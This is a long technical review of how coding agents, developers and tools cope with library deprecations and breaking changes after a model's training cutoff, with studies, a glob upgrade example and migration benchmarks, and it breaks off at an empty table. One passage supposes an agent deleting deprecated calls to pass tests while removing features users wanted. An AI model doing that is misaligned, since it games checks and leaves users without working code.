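# Measuring how coding agents handle deprecated and changed libraries past their training cutoff

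## What goes wrong when a library changes after a model was trained?

A software library is ready-made code that other programs use. Programs use a library through its functions, classes and parameters, which make up its application programming interface, or API. Most libraries keep changing after their first release, and a program written for one version may fail or behave differently with a later one.

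A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to finish a task. The model learns about a library from text collected before a certain date. If the library changes after that date, the agent either finds out about the change while it works or writes code for a version that the project no longer uses.

### Versions and kinds of change

A program lists the libraries it depends on in a file called a manifest, which may allow a range of versions or "pin" exactly one. npm, the package manager for JavaScript, also writes a lockfile. According to npm's *package-lock.json* page, this file describes the exact tree of installed packages, so that every colleague and server gets the same one. An agent therefore needs to work with the version installed in the project, which may be old. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined about 70,000 manifests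 from public Python projects for *LibEvoBench*, a test of what models know about library versions. A large share of the pinned libraries were well behind the latest release, some by several years.

Many maintainers number their releases by semantic versioning, a convention set out in SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*. A version number has the form major.minor.patch. Maintainers raise the patch number for a bug fix, the minor number for an addition that leaves existing code working, and the major number for any incompatible change to the public API. An upgrade from 8.1.0 to 8.2.0 should therefore be safe, while an upgrade to 9.0.0 may not be. While the major number is zero, anything may change at any time. The convention depends on the maintainers' judgment. In *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 97 studies and found that version numbers alone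 do not reliably show whether an upgrade is safe.

The mildest change is an addition, which existing code can ignore. Deprecation is the next mildest. A deprecated API still works, but its maintainers advise against using it and usually plan to remove it. Under semantic versioning, they should deprecate a function in at least one minor release before removing it in a major one. In Python, calling a deprecated function typically triggers a warning at runtime. In *PEP 702*, a proposal that Python has since adopted, Zijlstra (2022) pointed out that developers easily miss these warnings, because they may run their tests with warnings switched off or the tests may never reach the line in question. Python's own developers had to reverse the removal of some long-deprecated testing features from version 3.11 because users needed more time.

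A breaking change makes code written for an earlier version of a library fail or behave differently. Maintainers may remove, rename or move a function, as when the Python library pandas replaced `pd.rolling_mean` with `pd.DataFrame.rolling`. They may change its parameters, as when the web framework Django dropped the optional argument `context_instance` from one of its functions, and calls that still passed it crashed. They may also change what a function does while keeping its name and parameters the same.

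Changes that affect only behavior may be the most common kind. Chen and colleagues cite a count of 1,519 breaking changes in npm packages, of which 68.1 percent altered behavior only. Removals made up 13.9 percent, changed signatures (the parameters a function takes and the type of value it returns) 8.8 percent and renamings 7.3 percent. These shares depend a good deal on how researchers count. In a Python study cited in the same review, 96.4 percent of breaking changes were removals. Behavioral changes are easy to undercount because finding them takes a person or a well-aimed test, whereas a tool can list missing functions by comparing the code of two versions. In one of the review's examples, the maintainers of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, changed the default value of a setting called `gamma` in one type of classifier. In a documented case, the accuracy of unchanged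 code rose from 0.05 to 0.82 as a result.

### What a model carries over from training

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives 9 June 2026 as the release date. The model was therefore already about five months behind at release, and the gap grows for as long as people use it. The cutoff is also not always a single date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tried to locate the cutoffs of many models from their answers, found several with more than one partial cutoff, possibly because developers add data at different stages of training. A model's answer about its own cutoff can also be wrong.

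Besides lacking the newest version of a library, a model can confuse the older ones. Its training data contains code and documentation for many versions, and a typical snippet gives little indication of which version its author had installed. Cipollone and colleagues describe training as compressing all of this into one set of weights, with no explicit mechanism for keeping the versions apart. In PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three Python libraries for machine learning and numerical work, they found that between 33 and 71 percent of the APIs they tracked appeared, disappeared or changed their signature within the versions studied.

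A model that relies on remembered knowledge, meaning what it can produce from its weights alone, can therefore make two kinds of error. It can write an API as it was in a version older than the one installed (stale use), or write an API that exists only in a newer version (premature use). The same line of code can be stale in one repository and premature in another, depending on which version each has installed. A later training cutoff reduces stale use for recent releases but may worsen premature use, since the model then knows more about versions that an old project has not yet adopted.

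The damage either error does depends on whether the resulting failure is loud or silent. A loud failure produces an error message. In a compiled language such as Java, a call to a removed function usually stops the build; in Python or JavaScript, the error may not appear until the program loads the file or reaches the line. In a silent failure, the library accepts an outdated call without an error, but the call does the wrong thing. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) includes both kinds in its 73 migration tasks, which involve editing a program to run with a new version of a library or with a different library. One task with an explicit error covers Python's removal of its `imp` module. Other tasks contain silent changes, some have no safe repair, and a group of controls covers functions that did not change, such as SHA-256 hashing, where the old code is still right.

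A failure can also stay silent through testing and appear only later. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions an automated dependency upgrade at Spotify that passed the company's safety checks, then failed after deployment and affected users; Spotify reported it in September 2026. Cipollone and colleagues argue that a model looks something up when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge, and that an old call that still runs reveals no gap. This is a reason to expect silent failures to be particularly hard for agents, but they tested models without tools, so the argument is plausible but not yet tested on agents.

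### One upgrade worked through

The package glob finds files whose names match a pattern such as `*.js`. js-wacz, a tool for packaging web archives, used version 8.1.0 of it when Dependabot, a bot that proposes dependency upgrades, opened a request to move to 10.3.3. The bot changed only the version number. A human contributor then had to repair the code, which is why Luo and colleagues use the case to illustrate DepBench, their benchmark of real upgrades. The old source contained these two lines:

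```js
import glob from 'glob'
for (const file of glob.sync(path)) {
```

The contributor replaced them with these:

```js
import { globSync } from 'glob'
for (const file of globSync(path)) {
```

The difference is in how the module exports its contents. A JavaScript module can have one default export, which the importing file can give any name, and any number of named exports, which the importing file lists by name inside braces. According to its changelog, glob has had only named exports since version 10.

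A model working from memory of version 8 would write the old pair of lines, and the program would stop while loading, before the loop ran. SturmA (2025), *Glob Missing in NPM Source Code Build*, reports this error in Kendo UI, a library of interface components whose build had picked up a mismatched glob: "The requested module 'glob' does not provide an export named 'default'". This is stale use that produces a visible error. The reverse mistake would also produce one. In a project still on 8.1.0, the new import would fail because that version has no export called `globSync`.

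Only the import had to change. The README for glob version 10 lists `glob.sync()` as an alias of `globSync()`, so an agent could have written `import { glob } from 'glob'` and left the loop as it was. Socket, a company that scans packages for security problems, reproduces the README on its page about glob. A grader that searched the code for `globSync` would wrongly reject that answer.

The same upgrade also contains silent changes, because it passes through version 9, a full rewrite. Earlier versions sorted the list of files by default, but from version 9 the results are "never sorted". Code with a corrected import runs without errors but may process its files in a different order. Whether that matters depends on the program. The maintainers of Babel, a widely used JavaScript compiler, added a sorting step in *Bump glob to 10.3.12* to keep the old behavior. The order doesn't matter in the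 js-wacz test file, which used glob to work out how many files to expect.

Version 9 of glob also replaced callbacks with promises. A callback is a function that the caller passes in for the library to run once the results are ready. A promise is an object that the library returns immediately and that delivers the results later. JavaScript ignores surplus arguments, so an old-style call with a pattern, some options and a callback raises no error under version 10, but the callback never runs. An agent may also get no warning when it uses an option that is newer than the installed version. Babel's maintainers noted that glob 7 does not validate its options, so it accepts `dotRelative`, which was added in version 9.1, and does nothing with it.

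### What an agent can consult

An agent can look things up instead of relying on memory. A lookup here means reading documentation, release notes or the installed package before writing code. Several of these sources are usually available, and each covers a different part of the problem.

| Source | What it offers in the glob upgrade | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | The named imports, `globSync` and its alias | Which older forms have stopped working |
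| Release notes | The end of default exports and of sorting | Which lines of the project are affected |
| Migration guide, if the maintainers wrote one | Old and new forms together, with advice | Changes the maintainers did not think worth a mention |
| Type definitions | Names, parameters and return types | Behavior, such as the order of the results |
| Installed source code | What will actually run | What the maintainers recommend or plan to remove |
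| Error message | The export that is missing | The replacement, and every silent change |

Type definitions are machine-readable descriptions of an API that editors and type checkers use. This upgrade made glob's easier to find. Socket's *Comparing version 8.1.0 to 10.2.4* shows that the newer package declares its own, so an agent can read them on disk without going online.

These sources can contradict one another, most often because they describe different versions. In the version 9 README, which Socket also preserves, glob's maintainers wrote that the default export was also fine to use, which was no longer true in version 10. Documentation can also be too new. According to glob's more recent README, the command-line tool must be installed as a separate package as of version 13, but in version 10 it came with glob. Even a single page can be inconsistent. Socket's page for version 10 has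 its own introductory examples above the README, and they still use callbacks.

The conflict is harder to resolve when documentation and installed code disagree about the same version. Debian, a Linux distribution, ships its own copy of glob 10.3.6. Roucariès (2025), in *Reexport default*, patched that copy in April 2025 to restore the default export and "allow smooth upgrade", so the official changelog is wrong about the code that will run on such a system. Documentation can also leave things out. Cipollone and colleagues found that PyTorch had offered `torch.Size` from the start, but the official documentation omitted it until the release of version 2.4 in July 2024. The installed source determines whether a line will run today, but it is a poorer guide to whether the line is wise, because a function that the maintainers have dropped from the documentation may keep working for years before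 they delete it.

### What a passing test leaves open

Suppose an agent upgrades js-wacz and its code passes held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which decide whether its work counts. The line `import { globSync } from 'glob'` looks the same whether the agent read the README, inspected the type definitions, tried the old import and reacted to the error, or wrote it from memory. Memory is a serious possibility because the error message appeared in a public bug report in July 2025, half a year before the training cutoff of Claude Fable 5, and the new syntax is older still. Even if a log shows that the agent opened the documentation, the model might have written the same line without it.

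A failure also doesn't prove that the agent didn't read the documentation. An agent that followed the version 9 README could choose the default import and fail under 10.3.3. An agent that read nothing and kept the version 8 lines would pass with Debian's patched copy.

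## How do human developers respond to deprecated and changed libraries?

Open-source projects keep a dated record of every edit to their code and dependency lists. Researchers can use it to check whether the developers of a library's "clients" (the projects that use it) responded to a change, how long they took, and what they wrote instead. The record seldom shows why developers did nothing, so some researchers have also asked them.

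### Reactions to deprecation

*How Do Developers React to API Deprecation?* (Robbes, Lungu and Roethlisberger, 2012) is an early large study of Squeak and Pharo, two related dialects of the programming language Smalltalk. It used seven years of history from more than 2,600 projects with over 3,000 contributors, and followed 577 methods (functions that belong to a class) and 186 classes that library maintainers had deprecated. Deprecation led to later changes in client projects for only 80 of the methods (14 percent) and 13 of the classes (7 percent). Still, one deprecation affected more than 35 projects, when maintainers deprecated a widely used class called `FillInTheBlank` and moved its functions to another class.

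Many public functions have no outside users, so a lack of reaction to a deprecation doesn't always mean that people ignored it. Chen and colleagues cite a count of public methods in Maven Central, the main public repository of Java libraries, in which 87 percent were never called by other libraries.

The share is also low when researchers count projects instead of functions. In another study of Pharo, summarized by Chen and colleagues, API changes could have affected 61 percent of client projects, but only 5 percent reacted. The median reaction time was 34 days. Developers reacted faster when a new method replaced the old one outright (20 days) than when the old one remained valid (47 days). These medians exclude projects that never reacted, so they overstate how quickly the community responded.

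Smalltalk has a small community, and its habits might not carry over to a mainstream language. Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2016) tested this in *On the Reaction to Deprecation of 25,357 Clients* by repeating the Smalltalk study on GitHub projects that used five popular Java libraries. They excluded projects that nobody had maintained in the previous six months, then recorded which clients had ever moved to a newer version of the library and how long after its release.

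| Library | Clients | Updated at least once | Median delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyMock | 649 | 10% | 272 |
| Guava | 3,013 | 20% | 72 |
| Guice | 654 | 8% | 909 |
| Hibernate | 6,038 | 41% | 63 |
| Spring | 15,003 | 74% | 69 |

Across the five libraries that Sawant and colleagues studied, 56 percent of clients updated at least once. Their conclusion that the vast majority of clients stay on one version fits EasyMock, Guava and Guice, but more than half of the clients use Spring. How often clients update seems to depend heavily on the library.

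Few of these clients ever called a deprecated method. The share was a little over 20 percent for EasyMock and Guava, under 10 percent for Hibernate and close to zero for Spring. Fewer than a third of the affected clients changed their version of the library. The researchers looked for reactions only among clients that changed versions, since a client that never upgrades keeps a working method and has little reason to act. Only a small fraction of them reacted, and most of those deleted the call instead of replacing it with the suggested alternative.

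Few Smalltalk developers reacted either, but most who did systematically replaced the old calls with the recommended ones, even though the Smalltalk maintainers had documented their changes less well than the Java maintainers had. Good documentation is therefore not enough to make developers follow it. The contrast between deleting and replacing is somewhat uncertain, because Smalltalk code does not declare types and Robbes and colleagues had to use heuristics to match calls to methods. A deletion is also hard to interpret, because the developer may have stopped needing the feature or may have removed something useful to get rid of a warning.

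The main finding held at a much larger scale. *To react or not to react* examined 297,254 GitHub projects with more than 1.3 billion method calls and found that most clients do not react to deprecation.

### How long old versions stay in use

In *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?*, Kula, German and colleagues (2017) studied changes to whole library versions, whereas deprecation concerns single functions. They reconstructed 852,322 dependency changes in 4,659 Java projects that were active in 2015. Many projects contained several separately built systems, and the median system had updated a dependency only once.

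Kula and colleagues took 2,736 library versions, none of them the latest, and divided each version's current number of users by the highest number it had ever had. The average was 81.5 percent and the median 85.7 percent, so a typical outdated version had kept more than four fifths of its peak number of users. JUnit 3.8.1, a 2002 release of a testing library, had kept all 342. They summarize the result as 81.5 percent of systems keeping outdated dependencies, but the figure is an average across library versions, not a share of systems.

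Security advisories led some developers, but not all, to stop using the affected library version. After an advisory about commons-beanutils 1.9.1, which had a patched release available, the number of users fell from 19 to 11 within nine months. After an advisory about commons-httpclient 3.1, the number of users rose from 165 to 209. The first fix for that library was incomplete, and its successor had a substantially different design, so switching took considerable work.

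Kula and colleagues asked projects that had not responded to an advisory why they hadn't. They could reach 64 and received 16 answers. Eleven of the 16 developers had not known about the vulnerability, which is the source of the paper's 69 percent figure. Eleven updated after the message, though not exactly the same eleven. Others explained that only their tests used the library, that another team was responsible, or that customers wanted new features first. One said a warning at build time would have been enough to make them upgrade. Sixteen answers are very few, and people who reply to a researcher may be more conscientious than most. Still, the answers suggest that developers often leave a dependency alone because they are unaware of the problem or busy with something else, and that many can upgrade quickly once they decide to.

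Developers who put off upgrading a library because upgrades cause trouble will probably face more trouble later. Chen and colleagues cite a Maven study in which 11.58 percent of updates to a library's latest version broke the client, compared with 4.35 percent of updates to the next version.

### Whether version numbers give fair warning

Developers might upgrade more readily if they could trust the version number. Semantic versioning requires maintainers to keep breaking changes for major releases. Raemaekers and colleagues tested whether they do, using a 2011 snapshot of Maven Central, and concluded that maintainers broke compatibility without regard for the convention. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with a new method, on the same snapshot and a later one that runs to 2018, and reached a different conclusion.

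| Share of releases with at least one breaking change | Raemaekers and colleagues, to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, same snapshot | Ochoa and colleagues, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 35.9% | 72.7% | 61.8% |
| Minor | 35.7% | 50.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch | 23.8% | 24.2% | 14.6% |
| Minor and patch together | 29.0% | 30.5% | 20.1% |

The first two columns differ because the studies used different methods. Raemaekers and colleagues counted every package, including those that nobody used as a library. Ochoa and colleagues required at least one client from outside the package's own organization, and only 17 percent of the packages met that condition. They also replaced clirr, the tool that compared versions, which had not been updated since 2005 and which other researchers had ranked the least sound of nine such tools. They ignored changes to parts of a library that its maintainers had marked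 as unstable, and they treated versions below 1.0, which are exempt from the rule, as a separate group.

On the same snapshot, the new method barely changes the share of supposedly safe minor and patch releases that broke compatibility, from 29.0 to 30.5 percent. That figure matters most to someone deciding whether an upgrade is safe. The share for major releases doubled. Major releases had looked no riskier than minor ones in the original data, but the re-analysis shows that the major version number does carry information about risk.

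In the longer data set, the share of minor and patch releases that contained breaking changes fell from 67.7 percent in 2005 to 16.0 percent in 2018. Ochoa and colleagues also report that 83.4 percent of all upgrades comply with semantic versioning. This measure is generous because it counts every major release and every release below 1.0 as compliant, whatever the release contains.

Most breaking changes do not affect a given client. In a random sample, 7.9 percent of clients would have broken on moving to the next release of a library; the rest did not use the parts that changed. The share was 5.0 percent for patch releases, 11.7 percent for major releases and 16.8 percent for releases below 1.0. Raemaekers and colleagues had found a significant impact on clients by inserting each change into the old library separately and counting the resulting compiler errors. Ochoa and colleagues think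 this method exaggerates the impact.

Even an addition to a library can break code that uses it. Version 3.1.0 of the Java servlet library, a minor release, added a method called `changeSessionId` to an interface, which is a list of methods that any class implementing it must provide. A class in Spring's testing module implemented that interface and now lacked a required method.

Both teams checked only whether old compiled code still links with the new version of the library. They would count a release with only behavioral changes as safe, so the true share of breaking releases is probably higher. Python's data science libraries contain many behavioral changes. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found 93 changed default values: 77 in scikit-learn, 11 in pandas and 5 in NumPy.

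### What helps people migrate

The simplest way for maintainers to help developers is to give advance notice of changes, but they often don't. Only 5.4 percent of Maven packages used deprecation tags at all, according to figures that Chen and colleagues take from Raemaekers and colleagues. Web API providers often give no warning either, which does more harm because the client cannot keep an old copy. In *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs*, Yasmin, Tian and Yang (2020) found 251 API versions that introduced breaking changes. For 87.3 percent of these, the provider had deprecated nothing in the previous version.

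Brito, Xavier and colleagues (2018), in *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs*, monitored 400 popular Java libraries for 116 days and emailed developers shortly after they made a change that looked breaking. Of the 102 developers contacted, 56 replied. Most said they had not deprecated the old version first because keeping it would add maintenance work. The developers confirmed 59 changes as breaking, only three of which were bug fixes. The main motives were new features, a simpler API and easier maintenance. Most of the developers planned to document the change, usually in release notes or a changelog.

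When maintainers deprecate part of a library, developers who use it need to know what to use instead. Yasmin and colleagues found that 45 percent of the web APIs with deprecated elements gave a replacement for every affected operation. Only 3 of 219 sent the calling program a warning when it used a deprecated element. *How Do Developers Use Migration Guides?* (Monno, Shimari and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis which found that 39 percent of 260 documents about deprecated Java APIs named no alternative.

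Error messages only partly help developers deal with changed libraries. Chen and colleagues review a study of behavioral changes in which nearly half of the exceptions for invalid input or state had no meaningful message. Almost all of them appeared deep inside the library, far from the function the developer had called.

A migration guide should be the most useful document, but Monno and colleagues found few among 101 Java libraries that had broken client projects. Of these libraries, 93 had release notes, but only 28 of those also had a guide, and the other 8 had neither. Guides can also be incomplete or wrong. Monno and colleagues cite a study of web APIs that found an omission and a mistake in the guide for the Chinese social network Sina Weibo.

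Monno and colleagues then studied how developers use the official guide for Log4j, a widely used Java library for writing log messages whose version 2 broke a lot of code written for version 1. They searched GitHub for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project together with their discussion, that linked to the guide. They found 64, dating from August 2015 to September 2025. A human author cited the guide in 38 of them, a human reviewer in 10, and a bot in the other 16. In 53 cases, or 83 percent, the link led to the whole guide rather than the section that applied.

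For a closer reading, the researchers excluded bots and links that appeared only in source code or pasted terminal output. Two of them independently classified the remaining 40 pull requests. Developers were carrying out the major upgrade in 22 of these and were not changing the Log4j version at all in 17. Some of the work in those 17 was repair after an earlier upgrade. The maintainers of Apache Kafka, a system for passing data between programs, upgraded Log4j in one pull request and then cited specific sections of the guide in three later ones. Upgrade work can therefore continue well after the version number changes, and developers may need the guide again when they find a problem they missed the first time.

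These numbers cover only developers who pasted a link. They exclude those who read the guide without mentioning it and those who relied on a forum answer. Monno and colleagues did not compare projects that used the guide with projects that did not, so their results do not show that reading it leads to a better migration. The pattern may not hold for other libraries, since Log4j has an unusually well-known guide and an unusually disruptive upgrade.

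### What "as good as a human" could mean

Most developers of the client projects in these studies never attempted a migration, so their inaction is poor evidence about their ability. An agent that completes any migration does more than the typical client, but that doesn't show it is more capable than the client's developers. Agents also usually start after someone has decided to upgrade, and most human projects don't get past that decision.

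Developers who carried out the same upgrade, as in the js-wacz case, make a better comparison. But upgrades that people tried and abandoned leave no finished repair to compare with, so a benchmark built from completed upgrades may be easier than the full range of work that projects need.

Human solutions are not always a good model for agents. In the study by Sawant and colleagues, most of the Java developers who reacted to a deprecation deleted the call. An agent that did the same could match the human edit and pass every test that does not cover the deleted feature, yet remove something the user wanted to keep.

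Developers also have clear gaps in their knowledge of compatibility rules. Chen and colleagues report a survey in which developers correctly answered 76 percent of questions about source compatibility, which is whether old code still compiles against a new version. They did worse on questions about programs that were compiled earlier and not rebuilt. Only 27 percent recognized that such a program can fail when a library method starts to return a more specific type. An expert with time, tools and documentation would do much better than the average developer working from memory, and that expert's performance is a third possible standard.

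Because developers migrate slowly, public code still contains old usage long after a replacement exists, and models learn from that code. Developers also sometimes keep old versions on purpose in the repositories where agents work. Some of the developers who responded to Kula and colleagues had left a vulnerable library in place because only their tests used it, which is a defensible choice. A benchmark that counted every outdated call as a failure would penalize those developers and reward an agent for updating code that its owner had decided to leave alone.

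## How much of a migration can software tools do?

Developers can hand part of an upgrade to a tool. Some tools only change a version number, while others edit thousands of files and call a language model for the harder parts. All of these tools follow steps in an order that people set in advance, whereas a coding agent chooses its own steps as it works.

### Update bots

An update bot checks for newer releases of the libraries in a project's manifest. When it finds one, it changes the version number and opens a pull request. Dependabot and Renovate are two such bots, and Dependabot proposed the glob upgrade in js-wacz. These bots don't change the code that calls the library, so developers have to rely on the project's tests to find out whether anything broke.

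Changing the version number is often enough, since Ochoa and colleagues found that most clients don't use the parts of a library that changed. Many projects can also move to a newer version of Java itself without edits. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,554 popular projects that passed their tests on Java 8, and 73 percent also built on Java 17, which came out seven years later.

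*DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that developers frequently ignore bots' upgrade pull requests because the upgrades break their builds. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022), which combined repository data with a survey, found important limitations in Dependabot's design and suggested studying whether program analysis could help developers judge if an upgrade is compatible.

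### Hand-written rules

A codemod is a script that rewrites code according to handwritten rules. OpenRewrite does this for Java and Coccinelle for C, notably in the Linux kernel. Such tools usually work on a syntax tree, which represents every call, argument and import in the code as a separate node.

Google, for example, is phasing out Joda-Time, an older Java library for dates and times, in favor of Java's own `java.time` package. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, list the replacements, including one for this call:

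```java
import org.joda.time.Duration;
Duration timeout = Duration.millis(500);
```

A rewrite rule would handle it in four steps:

1. The tool parses the file and looks for a call to a method named `millis` with one argument. Unlike a text search, it skips the same word in a comment.
2. It checks types, to confirm that `Duration` means Joda-Time's class here. Java's own class has the same short name.
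3. It changes the method name to `ofMillis`, keeps the argument and replaces the import.
4. It turns the tree back into text with the original spacing and comments, so that a reviewer sees only the lines that changed.

```java
import java.time.Duration;
Duration timeout = Duration.ofMillis(500);
```

The variable `timeout` now has a different type, so the tool also needs rules for later uses of it. For instance, a call to `getMillis()` has to become `toMillis()`. If the program passes the value to a component that still uses Joda-Time, someone has to add a conversion between the two types.

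The type check is harder in Python. Version 2 of Pydantic, a library for validating data, replaced the method `dict()` with `model_dump()`. Python code doesn't have to declare types, so a tool that finds `item.dict()` may be unable to tell whether `item` is a Pydantic object.

Some changes have no fixed replacement. Joda-Time's `Interval` type, a stretch of time with a definite start and end, has no counterpart in `java.time`. Google's engineers use a range between two instants instead, and they have to rework the functions and interfaces that handled intervals. They also have to make sure the range includes its start but not its end, as an `Interval` does.

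A rule can also miss a necessary change because the affected line doesn't mention the API. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a migration that widened identifiers from 32 to 64 bits. In the paper's example, a program reads the first bit of an identifier by shifting it 31 places. With 64 bits, the shift has to be 63, but the old code still compiles and silently gives the wrong result. A rule can't change every 31 to 63, because another 31 might be the number of days in a month. The rule's author could add a special case, but only after finding the problem, and by then it is quicker to edit the line.

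May and colleagues measured how much of a Java 17 upgrade OpenRewrite can do without human help. They chose 228 well-tested projects that did not build on Java 17 and applied a ready-made collection of upgrade rules. OpenRewrite could not construct its syntax tree for 69 projects, which counted as failures. Of all 228, 54.4 percent compiled on Java 17 after the upgrade, but only 7.0 percent passed their original tests. May and colleagues had deliberately left out the easy projects, and they point out that OpenRewrite is meant to save developers time, not to finish an upgrade alone.

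Rule-based tools do much better when the code is uniform. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the financial data company's move to a new build system for C++. In 1,877 of the migration tasks, the build files followed a strict company standard, and a generator without a language model could convert them.

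### Rules inferred from examples

Writing rules takes expert time, so researchers have built tools that infer them from past code changes. Suppose a developer replaced `pd.rolling_mean(prices, 5)` with `prices.rolling(5).mean()`. A tool can compare the two lines and replace `prices` and `5` with placeholders, so that the resulting rule also fits calls with other data and numbers.

These tools differ mainly in where they get their examples. Among the older ones that Yang and colleagues review, CatchUp! recorded the maintainers' edits to a library and replayed them in client projects, while LibSync learned from clients that had already migrated. Since most clients migrate slowly or never, examples from migrated clients can take a long time to appear.

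*MELT* (2023) avoids the wait by taking its examples from the pull requests in which maintainers change the library. It produced 461 rules from code examples in the pull requests of four popular libraries, and 114 more from examples it generated automatically. Making the rules more general increased matches ninefold. Applying the rules to client projects reduced warnings and made some failing tests pass. However, such a tool can derive few rules from changes that maintainers explain only in prose, while a language model can at least read the explanation.

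### Adding a language model

*MigrateLib* (Islam, Jha and colleagues, 2025) first tested how well models migrate code when given one simple request per file. The tests came from PyMigBench, a collection of real cases in which Python developers replaced one library with another. Replacing a library differs from upgrading to a new version because the new library may share few names with the old one. The study gave three models 314 migrations and compared the results with the developers' code.

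| Share correct | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole migrations | 26% | 49% | 57% |
| Individual changes | 89% | 89% | 94% |
| Imports | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| Function calls | 88% | 87% | 93% |
| One API replaced by several | 69% | 78% | 80% |
| Arguments that need a new type or value | 77% | 76% | 77% |

The figures for individual changes look better partly because they exclude files for which the model returned nothing usable. For Llama, this excluded more than two thirds of the changes. In a further 18 percent of migrations, GPT-4o made every required change but also made another change that could affect the program's behavior.

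These migrations all happened before the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen the finished code. The prompt also didn't say which version of the new library to use, though this could have been found in the project's files, so the models usually wrote for a recent one. In a few cases this led to premature use, where the code crashed because the project or its Python version was too old.

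Islam and colleagues then built MigrateLib, which combines the model with conventional program analysis. It runs the project's tests, finds the files that use the old library and sends them to the model one by one, with the library versions in the prompt. It then restores code the model skipped and adjusts functions that call newly asynchronous code (code that can wait for a result without blocking the rest of the program). It runs the tests again after each stage.

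For this tool, the researchers set up 717 new migrations in 175 projects, none of them taken from the projects' history. After GPT-4o's edits, 27 percent of the migrations passed every test that had passed before, and the repair steps raised the share to 32 percent. The researchers tried to finish 43 of the failed migrations by hand and completed 24, writing a median of 27 percent of the changed lines themselves. This median excludes the 19 they couldn't finish, so it probably understates how much work remains, although developers who knew the projects might have completed more.

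In *MigMate* (Kebede, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), the same group built MigrateLib into a code editor, where developers approve or reject each change. Eight participants, mostly undergraduates, replaced one library by hand and another with the tool. With the tool, the average time fell from about 25 to 11 minutes on one task and from 28 to 11 on the other. The study did not measure whether the finished code was correct, and participants could not use any language model for the manual task, so the comparison favors MigMate.

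### Supplying documentation

DepRepair, the system that Yang and colleagues built, deals with version upgrades and starts from the library's own documentation. It prepares three things for the model:

- A list of migration rules. A language model reads the release notes, guides and differences between versions, and reduces them to pairs of old and new APIs. For the Java testing library JUnit, one pair replaces `org.junit.Before` with `org.junit.jupiter.api.BeforeEach`.
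- A list of places to edit. The system searches the project for imports and calls that match the rules, and records each file and line.
- Guidance for the type of change. For a rename, the prompt asks the model to replace every occurrence. For several related changes, it warns that they must go in together. For a new design, it asks for a restructuring instead of one-to-one substitution.

The model receives all of this with the project's code and returns its edits in a single response. Yang and colleagues tested the system on 95 real upgrades of ten libraries, and counted a case as solved if the tests that the upgrade had broken passed again. (They call this collection DepBench, but it is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that includes js-wacz.)

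| Type of change | Cases | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 in DepRepair | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 in DepRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved imports | 23 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Renames | 27 | 81% | 93% | 63% | 78% |
| Several related APIs | 25 | 88% | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| New design | 20 | 55% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| All | 95 | 82.1% | 89.5% | 71.6% | 82.1% |

In the "alone" columns, the models had the project's code and the version numbers but no documentation. Their high scores suggest that they had learned much of what they needed during training. This is plausible because the upgrades include JUnit 4 to 5 and Vue 2 to 3, which are old and widely discussed. DepRepair's advantage might be larger for a library that changed after the training cutoff, but this test can't show whether it is.

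The form of the documentation mattered a great deal. Pasting in the raw release notes and guides lowered scores below those with no documentation, to 74.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 61.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 also fell to 61.1 percent when it had the rules and locations but not the guidance by type.

These percentages need some caution because the paper's counts conflict. It reports that OpenAI's agent Codex, used as a comparison, solved 83 of the 95 cases but returned no edits in 21. Both counts can't be right if every project fails its tests until someone repairs it.

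A system from the bank J.P. Morgan also reads migration guides where they exist. In *LLM Agents for Automated Dependency Upgrades*, Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues (2025) call its parts agents, but they follow a fixed workflow. One summarizes the code, a second uses the summaries and the guide to decide which files need changes, and a third edits them. The system then compiles the project, runs the tests and feeds back any errors, stopping if the same error keeps returning.

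The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o on three upgrades of a Java framework, in repositories they had built for the test. The paper's headline precision of 71.4 percent comes from one upgrade in which the system deleted seven lines, five of which the developers had also deleted. In that upgrade, the developers had deleted 37 lines and added 50, and the system reproduced only two of the additions. It did best on the upgrade with the most complete guide, where it matched 48 of 62 deletions and 13 of 38 additions. Exact matching is a strict standard, since a different line can be just as good. Each upgrade cost only 11 to 62 cents.

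### Migrations across whole companies

Google's accounts report how much model-written code remains after review. Its engineers use an index of the whole codebase to find places that may need editing. A version of Google's Gemini model further trained on the company's code writes the edits. Automated checks build the code and run its tests, and people review whatever passes.

This process changed 5,359 files in three months during a migration from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4. According to Nikolov and colleagues, about 87 percent of the model's code went into the codebase unchanged. Google's engineers had considered syntax-tree rules for this job but found too many special cases.

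People had to do more of the work in migrations that widened identifiers. Ziftci and colleagues report on 39 such migrations, which three developers completed in twelve months through 595 code changes. The model wrote 36 percent of these changes alone, a person revised the model's version in 38 percent, and people wrote the other 26 percent. The model accounted for 69 percent of the edited characters. The developers estimated that the system halved the total time, but nobody timed the work, and their feedback had helped shape the system.

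Bloomberg had more trouble getting its changes accepted. Corchero and colleagues report on two campaigns that used Claude models in 2026, neither of which was a library upgrade in the usual sense. One moved C++ projects to a new build system, and the other changed how Python programs declare and package their dependencies.

| Outcome after at least two months | C++ build system | Python packaging |
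|---|---|---|
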